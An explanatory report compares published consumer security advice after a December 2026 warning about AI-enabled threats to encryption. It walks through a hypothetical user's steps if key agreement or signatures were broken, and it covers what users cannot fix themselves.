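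The government's warning of 2 December would have passed this first step, since three US agencies had issued it. Users could then have installed updates, but they could not have carried out the third step because the agencies had not said which connections, if any, were unsafe. In *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare's Warning Over AI Encryption*, Skinner reports that Chenkai Weng, who works on applied cryptography at Arizona State University, complained that even cryptographers did not know which methods were affected or how badly.

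### Advice for the present

Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy told users to keep their software up to date to get the better algorithms as soon as possible. They also recommended unique passwords and two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password. In *Tech giants and the NSA urge faster encryption upgrades*, an article for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) also recommended updates and warned of fake alerts claiming that a user's encryption is broken. TechRadar's *'We're not doomed'* told readers not to panic and explained that the eight companies were addressing organisations.

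Scribner (2026), in *Here's how to secure your digital life as AI security warnings rise*, told readers to turn on automatic updates that day and to add two-factor authentication and a passkey to their email and bank accounts. Replacing reused passwords and setting up backups could wait until the next day. This order suits someone who has used one password on dozens of websites. Adding a second factor to two accounts takes a few minutes and protects the most important ones, while replacing dozens of passwords can take a whole evening.

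Ali Dehghantanha, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Guelph, told Skinner he expected calls and texts that mentioned an "urgent security upgrade" or told people to move their retirement savings somewhere safe. He advised people to hang up and ring the number on the back of their bank card. The Altoona Mirror's *Digital security basics to know* (2026) similarly warns about messages that pretend to come from a bank during an outage and ask the customer to reset a password.

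| Advice | Who gave it | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install updates | Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy; Arntz; Scribner; Skinner | The common first recommendation |
| Use unique passwords | Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy; Scribner; Skinner | Scribner leaves this for the second day |
| Turn on two-factor authentication | Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy; Scribner; Skinner | Scribner starts with email and the bank |
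| Distrust unexpected security messages | Arntz; Skinner; Altoona Mirror | Fake alerts, calls and reset links |
| Replace devices that no longer get updates | Skinner | Old phones, tablets and routers |
| Stop emailing scans of identity documents | Skinner | Also delete old ones from the inbox |
| Back up files and agree on a family code word | Scribner | For hacked devices and cloned voices |

The Altoona Mirror's article also connects the encryption warning with recent outages that had cut people off from their bank and email accounts, cancelled hospital appointments and defrosted supermarket fridges. In the article, Dray Agha of the security company Huntress says attacks that cause outages usually target large organisations, and that the main risk to ordinary people is temporary disruption. Readers worried about both problems need different advice for each, because changing a password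 won't restore a payment system that is down, and broken encryption might cause no visible disruption.

### If key agreement broke

Suppose Ruth has an online bank account, webmail, a messaging app, a password manager and an old router that no longer gets updates. Someone finds a practical attack on a key-agreement method that some of her connections still use. Anyone who can record her traffic, for instance by breaking into the router, can then read what those connections carry but can't forge signatures.

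Ruth first hears of the attack in a text message with a link. She ignores the link and types in the address of her phone maker's support page to look for a notice. Her browser can still verify that she has reached the right site, because signatures still work. She also looks at the television news, because someone who controls the router could alter the page after that check if the attack is fast enough to run while she is connected.

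Ruth then updates her phone, laptop, browser, messaging app and password manager. She can download the updates over a connection whose encryption is broken because they don't have to be secret. An eavesdropper can read an update but can't change it without invalidating the manufacturer's signature. She also checks whether her bank and email provider have upgraded their systems. Cloudflare Radar's website test would help if the replacement were the hybrid that browsers already use.

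Once they have, she changes her email password first. Most services send password-reset links by email, so a thief who could still read her inbox might undo every other change she made. She changes her bank password next, then the password for any account that shared one with her email or bank.

After a login, a website also sends a token over the connection that keeps the user signed in, sometimes for weeks. A thief who copies the token may be able to use the account without a password or a second factor, so users should also choose "sign out of all devices" wherever a service offers it.

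Two-factor codes from an authenticator app still give fairly good protection, because they typically change every 30 seconds. If breaking one connection took nine minutes, the time Google estimated for a quantum attack on a bitcoin key, the code would expire before the thief could read it. But the app calculates all its codes from a secret that the website sent when Ruth set it up. A thief who had recorded the setup could calculate every later code, so she should set up the app again after the upgrade. A passkey is safer than a password or a code, because its private key never crosses the connection.

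Ruth doesn't have to change the main password for her password manager if it is strong and she has used it nowhere else. Most managers turn the main password into a key on the device and never send the password, so an eavesdropper sees only a vault encrypted with AES. A shared vault may be less safe if the manager encrypts the vault's key with an older public-key method. Ruth can use the manager to create her new passwords.

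She can't change old chats, but she can search them for secrets. If she once sent her sister a door code or the password to a streaming account, she should change it. New messages become safe once both sisters have updated the app and it has switched their chat to the new method.

Replacing the router can wait a few days. A new router does not repair the encryption, but it removes an easy place for someone to record a user's connections.

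### If signatures broke

If the attack forges signatures but leaves key agreement intact, nobody can read Ruth's recorded traffic, and the passwords she sent to the real bank are still secret. But an attacker who controls her connection can show her a fake bank website with the right address and a valid-looking certificate, or offer her phone a malicious update that appears genuine.

Confirming the alert is therefore harder and more important. Typing in the bank's address no longer guarantees that Ruth reaches the bank. She can still trust the phone number on the back of her card, because the bank printed it before the attack and a forged signature can't change it. Visiting a branch would also work. Most fake alerts will come from ordinary scammers who can't forge signatures, but Ruth doesn't have to work out which kind she has received, because she can ignore the link and call the bank either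 way.

If a practical break came, updating would be the riskiest step, because attackers could forge the signatures that security checks on updates rely on. When a reader asked Scribner whether automatic updates might give hackers another way in, the answer was that these built-in checks help ensure that updates are legitimate, which is good advice today.

Ruth should usually install the update anyway. To send her a fake, an attacker also has to control her connection or break into the manufacturer's distribution system, and few people will face someone who can do that in the first days. Once installed, the real update can make her phone reject the old signatures, so her risk grows the longer she waits. She can reduce the risk by starting the update from the phone's own settings, never from a message or pop-up, and by using mobile data instead of her old router, which is the part of her connection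 a criminal could most easily take over. A journalist whose government runs the mobile network can't rely on these steps and might do better to ask the manufacturer how to verify the update another way.

Most of the secrets Ruth replaced in the first case can stay as they are. She needs to change only the passwords she typed into websites after the attack became possible, since one of those sites could have been fake. Her passkeys need attention instead, because a thief could forge her sign-ins until each website accepts a new kind of passkey and rejects the old one. Until then, a password with an authenticator code would resist this attack better, because neither depends on a signature. Fake login pages could still fool her, and an attacker could now make them much more convincing.

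The attacker might also be able to pose as one of Ruth's contacts. Scribner recommended a family code word to guard against calls in which AI imitates a relative's voice, and it would help here too. If Ruth's sister asks for money, Ruth can ask her for the word. This works because they agreed on it in person, before anyone had a reason to fake a message.

A real attack on elliptic curves might cause both problems at once. ML-KEM would still protect recordings of any of Ruth's connections that use a hybrid. That would leave her mainly with the signature problem, and Implicator's last step helps less with that.

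### What users cannot repair

A software update can't re-encrypt data that someone has already recorded. Ruth can make a recorded password worthless by changing it, but she can't change her medical history or what she wrote to a friend about her marriage. She can eventually replace a passport, but a US Social Security number usually stays with its owner for life.

Dehghantanha's advice to stop emailing scans of such documents is one of the few items on the week's lists that deal directly with recorded traffic, but it protects only future emails. Deleting an old scan from the inbox keeps it from someone who later breaks into the account, but not from an eavesdropper who has already recorded the email. Skinner also recommends freezing credit with the three US credit bureaus. A freeze makes it harder for a thief to borrow money with a stolen number, though it can't make the number secret again.

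Users also can't upgrade the other end of a connection. Portnoy told Skinner that people with an up-to-date browser should have nothing to worry about if "your bank has done its job", but customers have little control over whether it has. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) cites a report that only 27 percent of companies are on course to deploy the necessary protections in time. Large banks and email providers are probably ahead of the average, so a weak connection is more likely to involve a dentist's booking page or a small shop.

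Weng saw no mechanism that would force companies to upgrade. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends finishing the highest-priority work by 2031 and the rest by 2035, according to Arntz. A company could follow that advice and still leave some customers waiting more than eight years. Customers can ask a company about its plans or take sensitive business elsewhere. Portnoy wants large providers such as Microsoft and Slack to say publicly how they encrypt data so that customers can make that choice.

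### How much the general advice would help

Only the updates bring new cryptography to a user's device. Unique passwords help by limiting how far the damage spreads. Suppose Ruth has 80 accounts, 20 of them with companies that have not upgraded. If she used one password everywhere, a thief who read one login to any of those 20 could try it on all 80. With unique passwords, the thief could get into at most 20 accounts, and her bank account is probably not among them. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy give essentially this reason for their advice.

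Two-factor authentication helps against a slow attack on key agreement, but much less if the attacker can steal a login token or run a convincing fake website. Backups and credit freezes don't strengthen encryption, and a new passkey usually doesn't either, because most passkeys still use elliptic curves. The general advice mainly limits ordinary account theft.

This is still a sensible use of people's time, because ordinary theft is common. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) draws on a March and April survey of 4,682 US adults. Of those surveyed, 77 percent had received an email or text meant to get them to click a suspect link or attachment, and 55 percent had encountered a scammer who claimed to represent an organisation such as their bank. About three in ten had lost control of at least one online account, and 17 percent had lost money to a scam or cyberattack,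 although some got it back. By contrast, nobody had publicly identified a victim of the undisclosed weaknesses by 6 December.

Some of the coverage presented these habits as an answer to the cryptography news. Scribner wrote that advanced AI attacks "can now exploit" the encryption that protects almost everything people own, which goes further than the government's statement. The article then listed mostly ordinary precautions, and a reader could finish it believing that a passkey and a backup had dealt with the new threat. Skinner's article was clearer that companies have to do most of the work.

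### What users actually did

No survey of people's responses to the news seems to have come out by 6 December. Soghoian wrote that people were panicking, but he gave no figures, and posts on X are a poor guide to what most phone owners did. Scribner answered a question about automatic updates, so at least one reader was worried enough to wonder whether updating was safe. The fall in bitcoin's price is weak evidence of whether anyone updated a phone.

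Update rates and calls to support lines would be better evidence, though hard to interpret. Many phones and browsers update themselves, so a rise in updates in early December could have happened without anyone reading the news. It would be more convincing if more people had started updates by hand or turned on automatic updates.

Consumer Reports' survey gives a baseline from before the event, and the organisation has repeated some of its questions each year since 2022. Another round in spring 2027 could show whether more Americans had adopted the recommended habits. It would be hard to separate the effect of this one week from that of everything else that happened in between, including the outages the Altoona Mirror described.
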